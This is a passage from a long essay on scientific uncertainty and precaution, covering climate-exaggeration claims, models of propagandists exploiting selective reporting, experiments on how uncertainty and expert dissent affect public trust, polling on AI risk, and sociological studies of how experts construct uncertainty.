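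The criticism of targets is mostly fair. In 2018 *The Guardian* reported a UN warning that the world had 12 years to limit "climate change catastrophe". The IPCC report behind the story gave roughly 2030 as the deadline for keeping warming to 1.5 °C, a limit diplomats had chosen. Damage increases as the planet warms, but scientists have not found that catastrophe begins at 1.5 °C. Some ice sheets may have warming thresholds beyond which they would keep shrinking, but scientists are uncertain where those thresholds are.

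The essay is also right about the RCP8.5 scenario, which many researchers presented as "business as usual". It assumes coal use per person will increase sixfold by 2100, whereas analysts expect world coal consumption to slow or decline. Studies based on it can still help explore extreme outcomes, but a reader who takes their results as a forecast will expect too much damage.

On extreme weather, the charge is only partly justified. The essay's example is a heat wave in India that researchers said climate change had made 30 times more likely, although it was only about 1 °C hotter than it would otherwise have been. Both figures can be correct. Suppose the hottest day of each year follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 °C. If the average rises by 1 °C, a day that was 3.6 °C above the old average goes from a 1-in-6,300 chance to about 1 in 215, or 29 times more likely. A press release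 that gives only the larger number is misleading, but the calculation behind it isn't "absurd", the essay's word for the whole exercise.

The essay also uses evidence selectively. It says the IPCC found no major shift in hurricanes worldwide, but in its 2021 report the panel judged it likely that the share of tropical cyclones reaching the stronger categories had grown over four decades. Where scientists have not detected a trend, natural variation may be hiding it, as it would have hidden the early loss of ozone.

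The central forecasts of climate science don't support the charge of exaggeration. The 18 academic and government projections that Supran and colleagues used for comparison were about as accurate as ExxonMobil's. Of ExxonMobil's own 16 projections, four underestimated the observed rate of warming and two overestimated it. Exaggeration was more common in advocates' claims about deadlines and disasters than in estimates of how fast the planet would warm.

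The essay does find evidence of motive. It quotes Friederike Otto, a leading researcher on extreme weather, saying that her field was "originally suggested with the courts in mind". But she said this openly, and a study designed for use in court may still be correct. To match the tobacco case, the essay would need private documents in which advocates admitted that their public claims were false, and it cites none. Its best point is that advocates never needed to exaggerate, because not knowing how bad warming will be is already a reason to limit it. Lewandowsky and colleagues reached the same conclusion from the mathematics of expected damage.

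## Simulations and experiments on how doubt changes decisions

Company files show that tobacco firms set out to spread doubt, but researchers cannot measure how much difference the campaign made by observing the 1950s without it. They can make that kind of comparison on a small scale by simulating scientists on a computer or giving volunteers different versions of the same news. These methods isolate the effect of doubt but leave out most of politics.

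### How true results can mislead

Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, simulated scientists who must choose between two options. Option A succeeds half the time, and everyone knows this. Option B, which could be a new medical treatment, is slightly better, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. The simulation runs in rounds:

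1. Each scientist starts with a random degree of confidence in B. Those who think B is probably better test it a fixed number of times.
2. Scientists share their results with the colleagues they are connected to, and they all update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence.
3. Policymakers, who run no tests and start out skeptical of B, hear from some of the scientists and update in the same way.
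4. A propagandist sees every result and passes on to the policymakers only those in which B succeeded less than half the time.
5. The rounds continue until the scientists have all rejected B or are all more than 99 percent sure of it.

Every result that reaches the policymakers is genuine, and the propagandist does not influence the scientists. Yet under many settings, the scientists settled on the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite.

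This can happen because small studies often go wrong by chance. If a treatment works 60 percent of the time, about 17 percent of ten-trial studies will find fewer than half successes. For fifty-trial studies the figure is about 6 percent. Suppose a policymaker knows that the treatment works either 60 or 40 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, each study changes the odds that it works 60 percent of the time as follows:

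new odds = old odds × 1.5^(successes − failures)

where 1.5 is 60 divided by 40. A policymaker who starts out 25 percent confident follows three of the 20 scientists in the field. If each reports six successes in ten trials, which is typical, the policymaker's confidence rises to 79 percent. But about three of the 20 studies will have turned out unfavorable. If the propagandist forwards three studies with four, four and three successes, confidence drops to 13 percent, lower than it was before anyone did any research.

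The policymaker can avoid being misled by hearing from more scientists. The last column below gives the share of scientists the policymaker must hear from for their full reports to exactly offset the unfavorable results that the propagandist collects from the whole field. Below that share, the evidence the policymaker sees is misleading on average.

| How often the treatment works | Trials per study | Studies finding fewer than half successes | Share of scientists the policymaker must hear from |
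|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10 | 26% | 79% |
| 55% | 50 | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 10 | 17% | 24% |
| 60% | 50 | 6% | 2% |

Larger studies help so much because they go wrong less often and provide stronger evidence when they are right. For the same reasons, Weatherall and his co-authors found that policymakers did better when a fixed budget paid for a few large studies instead of many small ones. They blame the use of small studies on the way universities reward scientists, since researchers who need many publications have good reason to run them.

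Adding scientists to a field can help the propagandist. A policymaker who follows five scientists in a field of 20 hears from 25 percent of them, which is just enough to counter the propagandist when ten-trial studies test a treatment that works 60 percent of the time. If the field grows to 50 and the policymaker still follows five, the share falls to 10 percent, and the propagandist has more unfavorable results to pass on. A long scientific debate also helps a propagandist who is already winning, although earlier models of the same kind suggested that scientists are less likely to settle on a wrong answer if they take their time.

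The propagandist can also pay for research and publish only the results that suit them. Suppose they can fund 1,000 trials of a treatment that works 60 percent of the time. Their worst strategy is one large study, which would almost certainly favor the treatment. Their best is to run 1,000 studies of one trial each and publish the roughly 400 failures. But forwarding other people's results is often cheaper and more effective, and it is harder to dismiss as industry science.

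### "Fair" reporting

Journalists can unintentionally have a milder version of the same effect. From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine, a US federal policy, required broadcasters to cover controversial issues in a balanced way. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who reports one result for each side in every round and is the policymakers' only source. The policymakers still moved toward the truth, but much more slowly than if the journalist had picked two results at random or reported them all.

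They reach that conclusion because favorable studies provide stronger evidence on average. In ten-trial studies of a treatment that works 60 percent of the time, the average favorable study has about seven successes and the average unfavorable one has 3.6. But a favorable and an unfavorable study together provide only about a quarter as much evidence as two studies chosen at random.

### How far the model explains tobacco

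Weatherall and his co-authors conclude that their results, combined with the historical record, give strong reasons to think the tobacco companies' strategy was an important cause of the long delay in regulation. The model itself supports only the weaker claim that the strategy can work. In the model, a large effect leaves the propagandist little to share, and smoking's effect on lung cancer was very large, so selective sharing should have worked poorly in that case. This may be one reason the industry also supported sound research on other causes of cancer, such as Wilhelm Hueper's work on asbestos.

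The simulated policymakers are also easier to mislead than they need to be, because they don't consider how many studies exist. In 20 ten-trial studies, a treatment that works 60 percent of the time would produce about three unfavorable results, while one that works 40 percent of the time would produce about 13. A regulator who knows the total number of studies can therefore learn the truth even from the ones the propagandist selects. Regulators can get that total from public registers in which researchers list every study before it starts.

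### Margins of error

Real people don't update their beliefs by formula, so it takes experiments to find out how doubt affects them. Researchers have tested three kinds of uncertainty, which have quite different effects: a margin of error around a number, news that experts disagree, and not knowing where a danger begins.

Many officials and scientists worry that admitting to a margin of error will make the public trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 volunteers read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group read only the main figure, such as 1,484,000 people out of work. Another also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". A third read the main figure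 and a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and it "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 with the figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence.

Van der Bles and colleagues pooled the four online experiments and found that a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a very small effect, and had practically no effect on trust in the people who produced it. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in its source by 0.21. In the fifth experiment, about 1,500 readers of the BBC News website each saw one of three versions of a real story on unemployment. Adding a range of 3.7 to 4.1 percent to the official rate of 3.9 percent made readers see the figure as slightly less certain, but didn't significantly change their trust in it or in the statisticians.

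*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) confirmed the finding in a larger sample of 10,519 people in 12 countries, surveyed in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. All of them read that about 17 percent of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding the range, 10 to 34 percent, lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.26 for a vague statement of uncertainty. Only the vague statement significantly lowered trust in the source.

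Precaution usually concerns future harm, which people might treat differently. A second experiment by Kerr and colleagues, with 2,309 people in Britain, therefore included a forecast of 591 deaths a day for the coming week. Giving a range of 371 to 1,081 did not significantly lower trust in the forecast or the forecasters. But Kerr and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people trusted scientists less after seeing a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range.

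These results are good news for scientists who are honest about uncertainty, but readers may not notice how large the uncertainty is. When van der Bles and her co-authors halved or doubled the range around a figure, readers didn't find the figure significantly more or less uncertain. Some readers may keep their trust because they can't tell a narrow range from a wide one, and a regulator needs them to notice the difference. The experiments also measured trust in a number, not willingness to act on it.

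### News that experts disagree

Reports of disagreement among scientists do more damage. In *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) gave 1,000 Americans different accounts of how much scientists agreed about an environmental problem. Hearing about even a small dissenting minority made people doubt that the problem existed and reduced their support for dealing with it. Support was highest among people who heard nothing about the scientific debate, which suggests they assumed nearly all scientists agreed.

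If that is right, a few credible dissenters are enough to weaken support for regulation. Even an honest report of 90 percent agreement could lower that support.

On climate change, however, people don't assume that scientists agree, presumably because of years of public argument. In recent surveys in six European countries, the average guess at the share of climate scientists who accept human-caused warming ranged from 65 to 71 percent. The true figure is about 97 percent. McCright, Dunlap and Xiao (2013) found in a national survey that Americans who perceived more scientific agreement on global warming were more likely to support climate policy, as an earlier survey had found. But political orientation influenced both, and a survey can't show which came first. Some people may decide that scientists disagree because they dislike the policy.

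Experiments that correct people's estimates of scientific agreement help to answer this question. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) tested the effect of telling some of its 10,527 participants that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. The message moved their estimates of the consensus by about half a standard deviation and made them slightly more likely to believe in human-caused climate change, but it did not directly increase their support for public action. Dissent may therefore lower support for a policy more easily than news of agreement restores it, though the experiments on dissent and agreement differ too much in their samples and questions for a firm comparison.

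### Not knowing where catastrophe begins

In these surveys each person answers alone, but when many parties must share the cost of preventing a disaster, uncertainty about where the danger begins can stop them from cooperating even if they all believe the danger is real.

Suppose ten countries will each lose 15 if their combined effort falls below a threshold, and each country loses 1 for every unit of effort it contributes. If everyone knows the threshold is 50, each can contribute 5. A country that then withholds one unit saves 1 but loses 15, so no country withholds if it expects the others to contribute their share. Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 60. To be sure of reaching it, each country must contribute 6. Withholding one unit still saves 1, but it raises the chance of disaster by only one in 20, which is an average loss of 0.75 for that country.

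| What the countries know about the threshold | Saving from withholding one unit | Expected loss to that country | Expected loss to all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 50 | 1 | 15 | 150 |
| It is between 45 and 55 | 1 | 1.5 | 15 |
| It is between 40 and 60 | 1 | 0.75 | 7.5 |

In the last row, every country gains by withholding each unit, whatever the others do. Contributions therefore fall to zero, and each country loses 15 to avoid paying 6. The dividing line in this example is a range 15 units wide.

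In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had groups of ten students play a game of this kind for real money. When the players knew the threshold, they nearly always cooperated well enough to avoid the disaster. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference, as the example would predict, because a known threshold still makes every unit decisive. When the threshold itself was uncertain, cooperation collapsed. Their follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied the width of the range of possible thresholds and found that behavior changed sharply around the predicted dividing line.

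Other experimenters have found that an uncertain threshold still produces more cooperation than no threshold, and that groups do better when members signal early that they are willing to contribute. But players facing an uncertain threshold tend to pledge less than they propose and contribute less than they pledge.

By contrast, a single government that bore the whole loss would pay for the full safety margin in the last row of the table, because it would lose 7.5 by saving 1. An uncertain threshold therefore gives a single decision-maker a reason for caution but tempts each of many to free-ride. More public concern won't help much if everyone is already worried, but a narrower estimate of the threshold or a penalty for withholding might. In this example, a fine of 0.3 per unit would be enough.

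### Experiments on AI risk

Uncertainty about an AI catastrophe is mostly expert disagreement, not a margin of error. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to explain what it calls a "massive divergence" in their views. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, says in its *Paper Summary* that work by van der Bles and her co-authors shows it is "fine" to give the public numerical estimates of uncertainty. That is a fair summary of their experiments on unemployment and tigers, but it may not hold for a range that comes from experts' incompatible theories of what AI will do.

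Disagreement might even increase concern about AI. People who assume that scientists agree about a pollutant learn from dissent that the problem may be smaller than they thought, but people who have never considered an AI catastrophe may learn that some experts take it seriously. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people outside the AI companies increasingly hear numerical estimates of the danger as "a safety alarm". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard book talk that included discussion of both sides, and found that the median estimate of the risk rose from 50 to 70 percent. The survey had no comparison group, and people who attend a talk on AI risk are not typical of the public.

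Greater concern doesn't necessarily change what people want from government. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 American adults forecasts of "transformative AI" arriving as early as 2026 or as late as 2060. The earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about their jobs but barely changed their support for retraining programs or a universal basic income.

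Support for AI regulation may not depend much on beliefs about catastrophe. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), a report by the consultancy Engagious, found that people supported six policies, including government testing and compulsory incident reports, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. This evidence is weak because the message invited agreement by introducing the policies as necessary "in the absence of frontier companies taking safety seriously". If the finding is right, casting doubt on the worst scenarios would do less to prevent AI regulation than it did to delay action on climate change, because people have other reasons to want the rules.

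### From volunteers to legislatures

Volunteers who read one paragraph and answer immediately hear no rebuttal first, and they may forget the paragraph within a week. Real campaigns repeat their message for years, and so do their opponents. A single message could therefore have a larger or smaller effect than a campaign, and we can't tell which from these experiments.

Public opinion also moves for reasons that have little to do with scientific uncertainty. Millner and Ollivier (2015) point out that the share of Americans who believed the climate had been warming fell from 78 percent in July 2006 to 57 percent in October 2009, though climate science hardly changed. They argue that politicians are unlikely to support policies that conflict with what most voters believe. If so, a small shift in opinion could decide whether a bill passes when the public is evenly split, but have no effect when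 80 percent are on one side.

Legislators also differ from the people in these studies. They have staff who can read the whole literature, party leaders who control what comes to a vote, and donors and local employers to consider. A legislator who privately accepts the science may cite uncertainty because it sounds more respectable than voting no to please a large employer. Survey experiments can't detect this because they measure how doubt affects people who actually hold it.

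The threshold games omit most of the tools that governments use to make each other cooperate. Countries can negotiate for decades, trade a concession on one issue for help on another, and put tariffs on countries that refuse to join. They are also unequal, and a country that expects to suffer most of the damage may pay for protection on its own. Negotiators do have to overcome the obstacle found in these games, but how often students fail to do so in an hour is a poor predictor of how often governments will fail.

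## Field studies of scientists and the social construction of uncertainty

In the experiments on public trust, researchers chose how much uncertainty to put into a text, but in real disputes somebody first has to decide that a figure needs a margin of error and how wide to make it. Since the 1980s, sociologists and anthropologists have studied these decisions by interviewing scientists and engineers, observing them at work and reading the records of expert committees. They often conclude that uncertainty is "socially constructed", which can mean three things.

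The mildest claim is that people *select* which uncertainties to discuss according to their interests. In *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, the science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz (2004) notes that American conservatives were the most likely to say the science justified building a nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, while liberals were the most likely to say the science justified cutting carbon emissions. Hardly anyone disputes this claim. Even the climate scientist Stephen Schneider (2001), who criticizes this literature in *A Constructive Deconstruction of Deconstructionists*, accepts that values influence what scientists choose to analyze.

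Most of the field researchers hold the stronger view that institutions and professional roles shape how scientists measure and describe uncertainty, even when nobody means to mislead.

The strongest claim, *anti-realism*, is that there are no facts independent of the social process. More people are accused of this view than defend it. The geographer David Demeritt, in *The Construction of Global Warming and the Politics of Science*, attributes a similar view to several sociologists, including Harry Collins, who he says explain scientific knowledge entirely by social causes. But Collins later argued that experts should settle questions of fact. Demeritt himself thinks that electrons and the climate exist whatever we believe, but that our concepts of them depend on social practices. Paul Edwards, quoted by Schneider, calls the idea that agreement creates external reality "bordering on the insane".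 He treats constructionism as a method for studying why people believe a claim, setting aside whether it is true.

### Missile accuracy and the certainty trough

For *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie interviewed the people who designed guidance systems for American nuclear missiles. Small errors in the accuracy figures could make a surprise attack look much more or less attractive. Suppose a warhead destroys a missile silo if it lands within 200 meters. If half of all warheads land within 100 meters of their targets, about 94 percent will destroy them, but if half land within 200 meters, only 50 percent will. Nobody could measure wartime accuracy directly, because the United States tested its long-range missiles by firing them from California to an atoll in the Pacific, and in a war they would have flown over the Arctic.

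MacKenzie found that the missiles' designers knew what the tests left out and had some doubts. Officials who relied on the missiles without having built them had the fewest doubts, and outsiders, including supporters of rival weapons such as bombers, had the most. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the work therefore dips in the middle. *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) cites several pieces of research that suggest the same pattern for other technologies. Climate modeling seems to fit at least the part of the pattern that concerns designers. "The more you know about models, the less you trust them," the climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe says in The Christian Science Monitor's *Behind the climate hype*. If MacKenzie is right, a minister who asks a program's managers how reliable it is will get the most confident answer.

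The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen challenged this picture in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), after observing and interviewing climate modelers and the atmospheric scientists who worked with them. She found it hard to separate makers from users, because several groups contribute to a climate model and each relies on parts that others wrote. She also found makers were sometimes worse than users at spotting a model's faults. Meteorologists who wanted to check the models against real weather complained to her of a "fortress mentality" among the developers. One group of modelers joked about a "dream button" that would blow up a satellite when its data disagreed with their model.

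Climate Audit's *Truth Machines* (2006), a post on a climate skeptics' blog, quoted these passages as evidence that modelers trusted their models over observations. But as one reader replied, people who joke about destroying data show that they know about the problem. The modeler Isaac Held wrote in the same discussion that most of his colleagues "spend the bulk of their time confronting the models with observations". Steve Easterbrook, who has also studied climate modelers at work, reports on easterbrook.ca that they develop their models "slowly and carefully over many years". Lahsen could still be right, since people who choose all their own tests can test a model constantly and still miss a fault. But the meteorologists who complained to her also had a stake, because they wanted more say in the models.

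Bock and Pfenninger-Lee (2025) surveyed more than 160 energy modeling experts and found two broad camps. One sees models as approximating an objective reality, while the other sees their results as dependent on values and circumstances. Two modelers could therefore describe the same result to a minister with quite different degrees of confidence.

### How scientists admit uncertainty and keep their authority

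Scientists who advise governments have to admit that they are unsure without suggesting that officials should ignore them. Simon Shackley and Brian Wynne studied how climate scientists do this in *Representing uncertainty in global climate change science and policy* (1996). They identified "boundary-ordering devices", ways of talking that scientists and officials both accept but understand differently. For example, both can agree that "more research will reduce the uncertainty" and support the same research budget, even if the scientist means that researchers will understand clouds better and the official expects a narrower forecast and an easier decision.

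Sarewitz saw something similar as a member of a National Research Council panel between 2001 and 2003. The panel was writing a report on climate feedbacks, the processes that amplify or dampen warming, and planned to include the words "Characterizing and Reducing Uncertainties" in the title. The draft warned that more research might not reduce the uncertainty of climate projections in the near future. Reviewers fairly objected that the panel used "uncertainty" in several senses without defining them, but they asked the panel to delete the discussion rather than improve it. An internal memo called the draft's focus on model uncertainty "unacceptable for institutional reasons", because it described the aim of a multibillion-dollar program in terms that only scientists would care about. The final version kept the promise that research would reduce uncertainty but dropped the warning, and its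 title no longer mentioned uncertainty. This is Sarewitz's own account, though he quotes the documents.

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2012) argue that scientists value restraint, and so tend to favor less surprising and less alarming conclusions. If they are right, an official assessment may understate a danger even without pressure from industry.

### Taking evidence apart in US rulemaking

When an American agency proposes a rule, companies and campaigners attack the science behind it, and the agency then needs a plausible scientific case for its final decision. In *Contested Boundaries in Policy-Relevant Science* (1987), the legal scholar Sheila Jasanoff describes this process as taking scientific claims apart and rebuilding them. Her main example is the regulation of chemicals that may cause cancer.

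Suppose a chemical causes tumors in an extra 10 percent of rats at 100 times the dose that people receive, and that people are as sensitive as rats. If the risk is proportional to the dose, the chemical will cause one extra cancer per 1,000 people. If the risk rises with the square of the dose, it will cause one per 100,000, and if there is a safe threshold, it may cause none. The rat study can't show which of these is true, and a direct test may be impossible. The physicist Alvin Weinberg calculated in 1972 that detecting the genetic effect of a very low dose of radiation would take about eight billion mice. He used the term "trans-science" for such questions, which scientists can be asked but can't answer.

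The rule depends on which of the three curves is chosen, so it matters who chooses. If the choice counts as science, a company can demand proof before the agency acts, but if it counts as policy, officials can pick the most cautious curve on their own authority. Jasanoff found that scientists, officials and interest groups all drew the line between science and policy where it suited their interests, using terms such as "risk assessment", "risk management" and "peer review". The uncertainty about applying results from rats to people did not come from their arguments, but a less combative procedure might have left most of the public unaware of it.

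### Why more research can deepen a dispute

Sarewitz goes further and argues that research often makes such disputes worse. He begins with the 2000 US presidential election, which depended on Florida's vote count. George W. Bush's certified lead was 537 votes, and more than 175,000 ballots had gone uncounted because they seemed to show no choice or more than one. A newspaper's unofficial recount later found that either candidate could have won, depending on which ballots counted as valid. If a panel of experts had been asked to decide the winner, it would have had to choose a rule for which ballots to count, and each party would have preferred the experts whose rule favored its candidate. Instead, the courts ended the dispute in 36 days without establishing who had received more votes.

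Environmental disputes involve far more facts, and each side can build a respectable case from sound research. Sarewitz calls this an "excess of objectivity". He adds that scientific disciplines tend to come with values. When oceanographers proposed to measure global warming by timing sound waves across the ocean, biologists objected that the noise might harm whales. A National Research Council study could neither confirm the harm nor rule it out. The oceanographers took this as permission to go ahead, while the biologists took it as support for their objection.

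The most bitter dispute Sarewitz describes began in 2001, when the microbial ecologist Ignacio Chapela and his student David Quist reported that genes from modified maize had spread into native Mexican varieties. Wayne Parrott, who engineers crops, said the study was "not worth the paper it's written on". Allison Snow, who studies how genes spread among plants, found half of it weak and half well supported. Sarewitz attributes the difference to their disciplines. Two scientists are thin evidence for that, but he also cites a 1993 survey in which scientists' views of the risk from nuclear waste varied with their field. Scientists' views could also shape their choice of discipline, since people who care about wild plants may become ecologists, and Sarewitz leaves this open.

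Yucca Mountain is his best example. The safety of the site depended on how fast water moved through the rock, because water could corrode the containers and carry the waste away. For more than a decade, studies sponsored by the Department of Energy, which was responsible for the site, put the rate between 0.1 and 1 millimeter a year, slow enough to meet the safety standard. Outside reviewers pushed the department to dig a tunnel and take samples. The samples contained traces of fallout from nuclear weapons tests, so some water had traveled 300 meters down in less than 50 years. Seven outside experts then put the rate between 1 and 30 millimeters a year. The department's scientists had probably not biased their results on purpose, but they had little reason to question a figure that suited their employer.

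Sarewitz presents this as a case of research increasing uncertainty. I think it shows an institution understating the uncertainty until outsiders made it investigate. The wider range was better than the narrow one, although later attempts to repeat the fallout analysis gave inconsistent results.

Sarewitz also argues that scientists express more certainty when less is at stake. In 1985, government seismologists forecast a 95 percent chance that a moderate earthquake would strike near Parkfield, in a thinly populated part of California, by 1993. It struck in 2004. Sarewitz believes they would have been less confident about a fault under San Francisco. That is plausible, but a single forecast is not enough to check it.

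His account of climate sensitivity has aged less well. For over two decades, the official range had stayed at 1.5 to 4.5 °C despite great improvements in the models. He cites Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues, who attributed this to negotiation among modelers who knew a change would have political consequences. In 2021, however, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4 °C, after researchers combined evidence from cloud physics, recent warming and ancient climates. It took more than 40 years for these different disciplines to converge.

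Sarewitz was right about the politics. In 2004, when satellites still showed less warming than ground thermometers, he predicted that resolving the mismatch "would not really solve anything". Within about two years, scientists had traced most of the mismatch to errors in the satellite and weather balloon data, but the political fight continued.

Sarewitz proposes arguing about values first. During a "quiet period", anyone who made a scientific claim in public debate would also have to state their values and interests. This might have helped with genetically modified food, which many Europeans said they would refuse even if it were safe and cheaper. It helps less with a danger that people know about only because scientists found it. Settling the politics first can also mean ignoring the evidence. Congress let the Yucca Mountain project proceed in 2002, while doubts about the site were growing,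 because the party that favored it had gained power.

### Post-normal science and wider peer review

Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz would instead change who reviews the evidence. In the early 1990s they introduced the term "post-normal science" for cases where "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high, and decisions urgent" (quoted in Amodio, *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance*). The name refers to the historian Thomas Kuhn's "normal science", in which researchers who share assumptions solve puzzles. They argue that in post-normal cases, specialists shouldn't be the only judges of whether evidence is good enough to act on, and would add an "extended peer community" that includes the people a decision affects.

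Sheep farmers in Cumbria, England, show what such people can contribute. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, radioactive cesium fell on their hills, and the government banned them from selling their sheep. Officials expected the ban to last three weeks, because cesium binds to clay soil and grass then stops absorbing it. But the soil on the hills was acid peat, where cesium stays available to plants, and some restrictions lasted until 2012. Wynne interviewed the farmers and found that they knew things about the land and their animals that the scientists had overlooked. For example, when scientists penned sheep in small plots for an experiment, the farmers warned that hill sheep would not thrive in pens, and the scientists had to abandon the experiment.

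Deciding who belongs in the wider community is much harder when interest groups are trying to get in. Lahsen (2005), in *Technocracy, Democracy, and U.S. Climate Politics*, warns that media campaigns by political interests complicate any plan to open expert decisions to the public. More than 17,000 people signed a petition denying that there was convincing evidence of catastrophic warming. Demeritt (2006), in *Science studies, climate change and the prospects for constructivist critique*, points out that the solid-state physicist Frederick Seitz organized it and that most signatories had no special knowledge of the climate.

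Collins and Robert Evans proposed that relevant knowledge should determine who helps to decide the facts. People with direct experience would take part, with or without formal qualifications, and everyone would help to decide what to do about the facts. The sheep farmers would qualify to discuss grazing, but Seitz would not qualify to discuss climate. Critics such as Jasanoff and Wynne reply that somebody must first choose the question, and that this choice involves values. For example, a study of total greenhouse emissions treats methane from a poor farmer's rice field like exhaust from a rich family's second car. That is a good reason to involve the public in choosing the questions, but not in deciding how much methane a rice field emits.

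Amodio also wants wider participation in AI regulation, and objects that the European Union's AI Act leaves much of the detail to industry-led standards bodies, which can influence whose expertise matters and which harms count.

### The charge of helping denialists

By the mid-1990s, critics were warning that constructionists helped polluters. The environmental sociologists Riley Dunlap and William Catton argued that if people saw global change mainly as a social construction, it would seem to pose "little threat to the future of our species". The physicist Alan Sokal, who had tricked a cultural studies journal into publishing a nonsensical article, said such theories would do nothing to prevent global warming. In 2004 Bruno Latour asked whether he had been wrong to help found science studies.

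Skeptics used similar methods. They often targeted the "hockey stick" graph, which reconstructs a thousand years of temperatures from tree rings, ice cores and other natural records. Building it took many judgments about which records to use and how to combine them. Stephen McIntyre, who ran Climate Audit, attacked its statistics, and Republicans in Congress demanded that its creators explain their methods and funding. Some climate scientists came to see sociologists as part of the problem. After two sociologists studied emails leaked from a British climate research unit, RealClimate (2011), a blog by climate scientists, complained that their analysis hinted "that everything is not as it should be".

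Demeritt replies that the skeptics rely on a view of science that constructionists reject, in which proper science consists of pure facts and any sign of human judgment discredits a finding. If people understood that all science involves judgment, pointing it out in a particular case would not discredit the finding. He also blames politicians who present a policy as dictated by science, because people who oppose the policy for other reasons then have to attack the science.

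This shows that the scholars didn't make the skeptics' mistake, but they may still have helped the skeptics. Much of the public does believe in pure facts, and will doubt a graph when told about the judgments behind it. Condemning skeptics for hiding their political motives behind technical objections, as Demeritt also suggests, doesn't help a legislator decide whether the graph is right. In 2006, a National Academy of Sciences committee checked the evidence and largely supported the graph.

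The public health scholar Kenneth Rochel de Camargo (2026), in *Social Studies of Science and denialism*, concludes that constructionism is essential but insufficient. Its methods assume that scientists are trying to produce knowledge, even if they are biased, so they are poorly suited to studying people who distort science on purpose. He recommends also studying how interested parties produce ignorance, a field the historian Robert Proctor named "agnotology". The stakes can be very high, as in South Africa, where President Thabo Mbeki delayed HIV treatment, relying partly on scientists who lacked the relevant expertise. An estimated 300,000 people died as a result.

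De Camargo separates denialism from honest criticism mainly by intent, which he admits is hard to establish without internal documents. Mbeki's case is also difficult because he may well have been sincere. Patients needed to know whether the drugs worked, and trials had already shown that they did.

### Whether facts lie beneath the uncertainty

Schneider responds "So what?" to the discovery that science is a social construction. He wants to know whether the construction changed the result. Some early climate models drifted away from the present climate unless modelers added artificial flows of heat and water between the ocean and the air. Demeritt argued that these adjustments made the models look realistic by "covering up systematic errors". Schneider replied that modelers had published accounts of the problem many times. By the mid-2000s most models no longer needed the adjustments and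 projected about as much warming as before, so the adjustments had made little difference to the answer. At Yucca Mountain, by contrast, the department's middle estimates were at least ten times too low if the outside experts were right.

The field studies therefore support the claims that people select uncertainties according to their interests and that institutions shape those uncertainties, but the size of the effect varies from case to case. Researchers mostly studied public controversies, where social pressure is probably greatest, so their work doesn't show how much that pressure distorts ordinary science.

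Field studies of scientists don't support anti-realism. The method Edwards describes sets aside whether a claim is true, so it can't give researchers grounds for concluding that the claim is neither true nor false. Edwards argues that truth can't be what makes a belief credible, because people have believed many things that "later turned out to be false". This shows only that people can believe something that isn't true. Truth can still help explain other beliefs, just as travelers in a desert sometimes see water because there is a lake, even though at other times they see a mirage. Edwards's premise also assumes that there are facts, since a belief can turn out to be false only if it contradicts one.

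Anti-realism is more plausible about probabilities than about the world. The 95 percent figure for Parkfield described the seismologists' confidence, not a property of the fault, and another group might reasonably have chosen 70. But confidence can be tested. If forecasters assign a 95 percent probability to each of 20 independent events and only 12 happen, they are overconfident, whatever institution they work for. A regulator can ask for the forecasters' record or, if none exists, ask a second group with different interests for its own estimate.

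## Past warnings, false alarms and the costs of precaution

Both sides in the argument over precaution appeal to regulators' track record. Supporters cite asbestos, which Britain banned a century after a factory inspector first warned about it. Critics cite false alarms and useful products that people went without. These examples don't show whether regulators have more often acted too late or been too cautious, because the people who cite them usually pick them to make a point.

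### How the European Environment Agency chose its cases

The best-known collection of ignored warnings is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). The agency commissioned fourteen histories of hazards, including asbestos, benzene, overfishing and mad cow disease. It asked the authors when the first credible warning came, what regulators did about it, what their action or inaction cost, and what others could learn.

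The editors chose well-known hazards that scientists now understood well enough to judge how governments had handled them, so all fourteen are false negatives. They also looked for false positives and invited industry representatives to submit some. The representatives pointed to an American publication with about 25 examples but, by the editors' account, didn't accept an offer to submit the strongest half-dozen.

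Most of the authors had taken part in the events they described, as the editors acknowledge. They knew the material very well but were hardly neutral. Joe Farman, who wrote the ozone chapter, had discovered the ozone hole, and Morris Greenberg, who co-wrote the asbestos chapter, had helped set up the first register of asbestos-related cancers.

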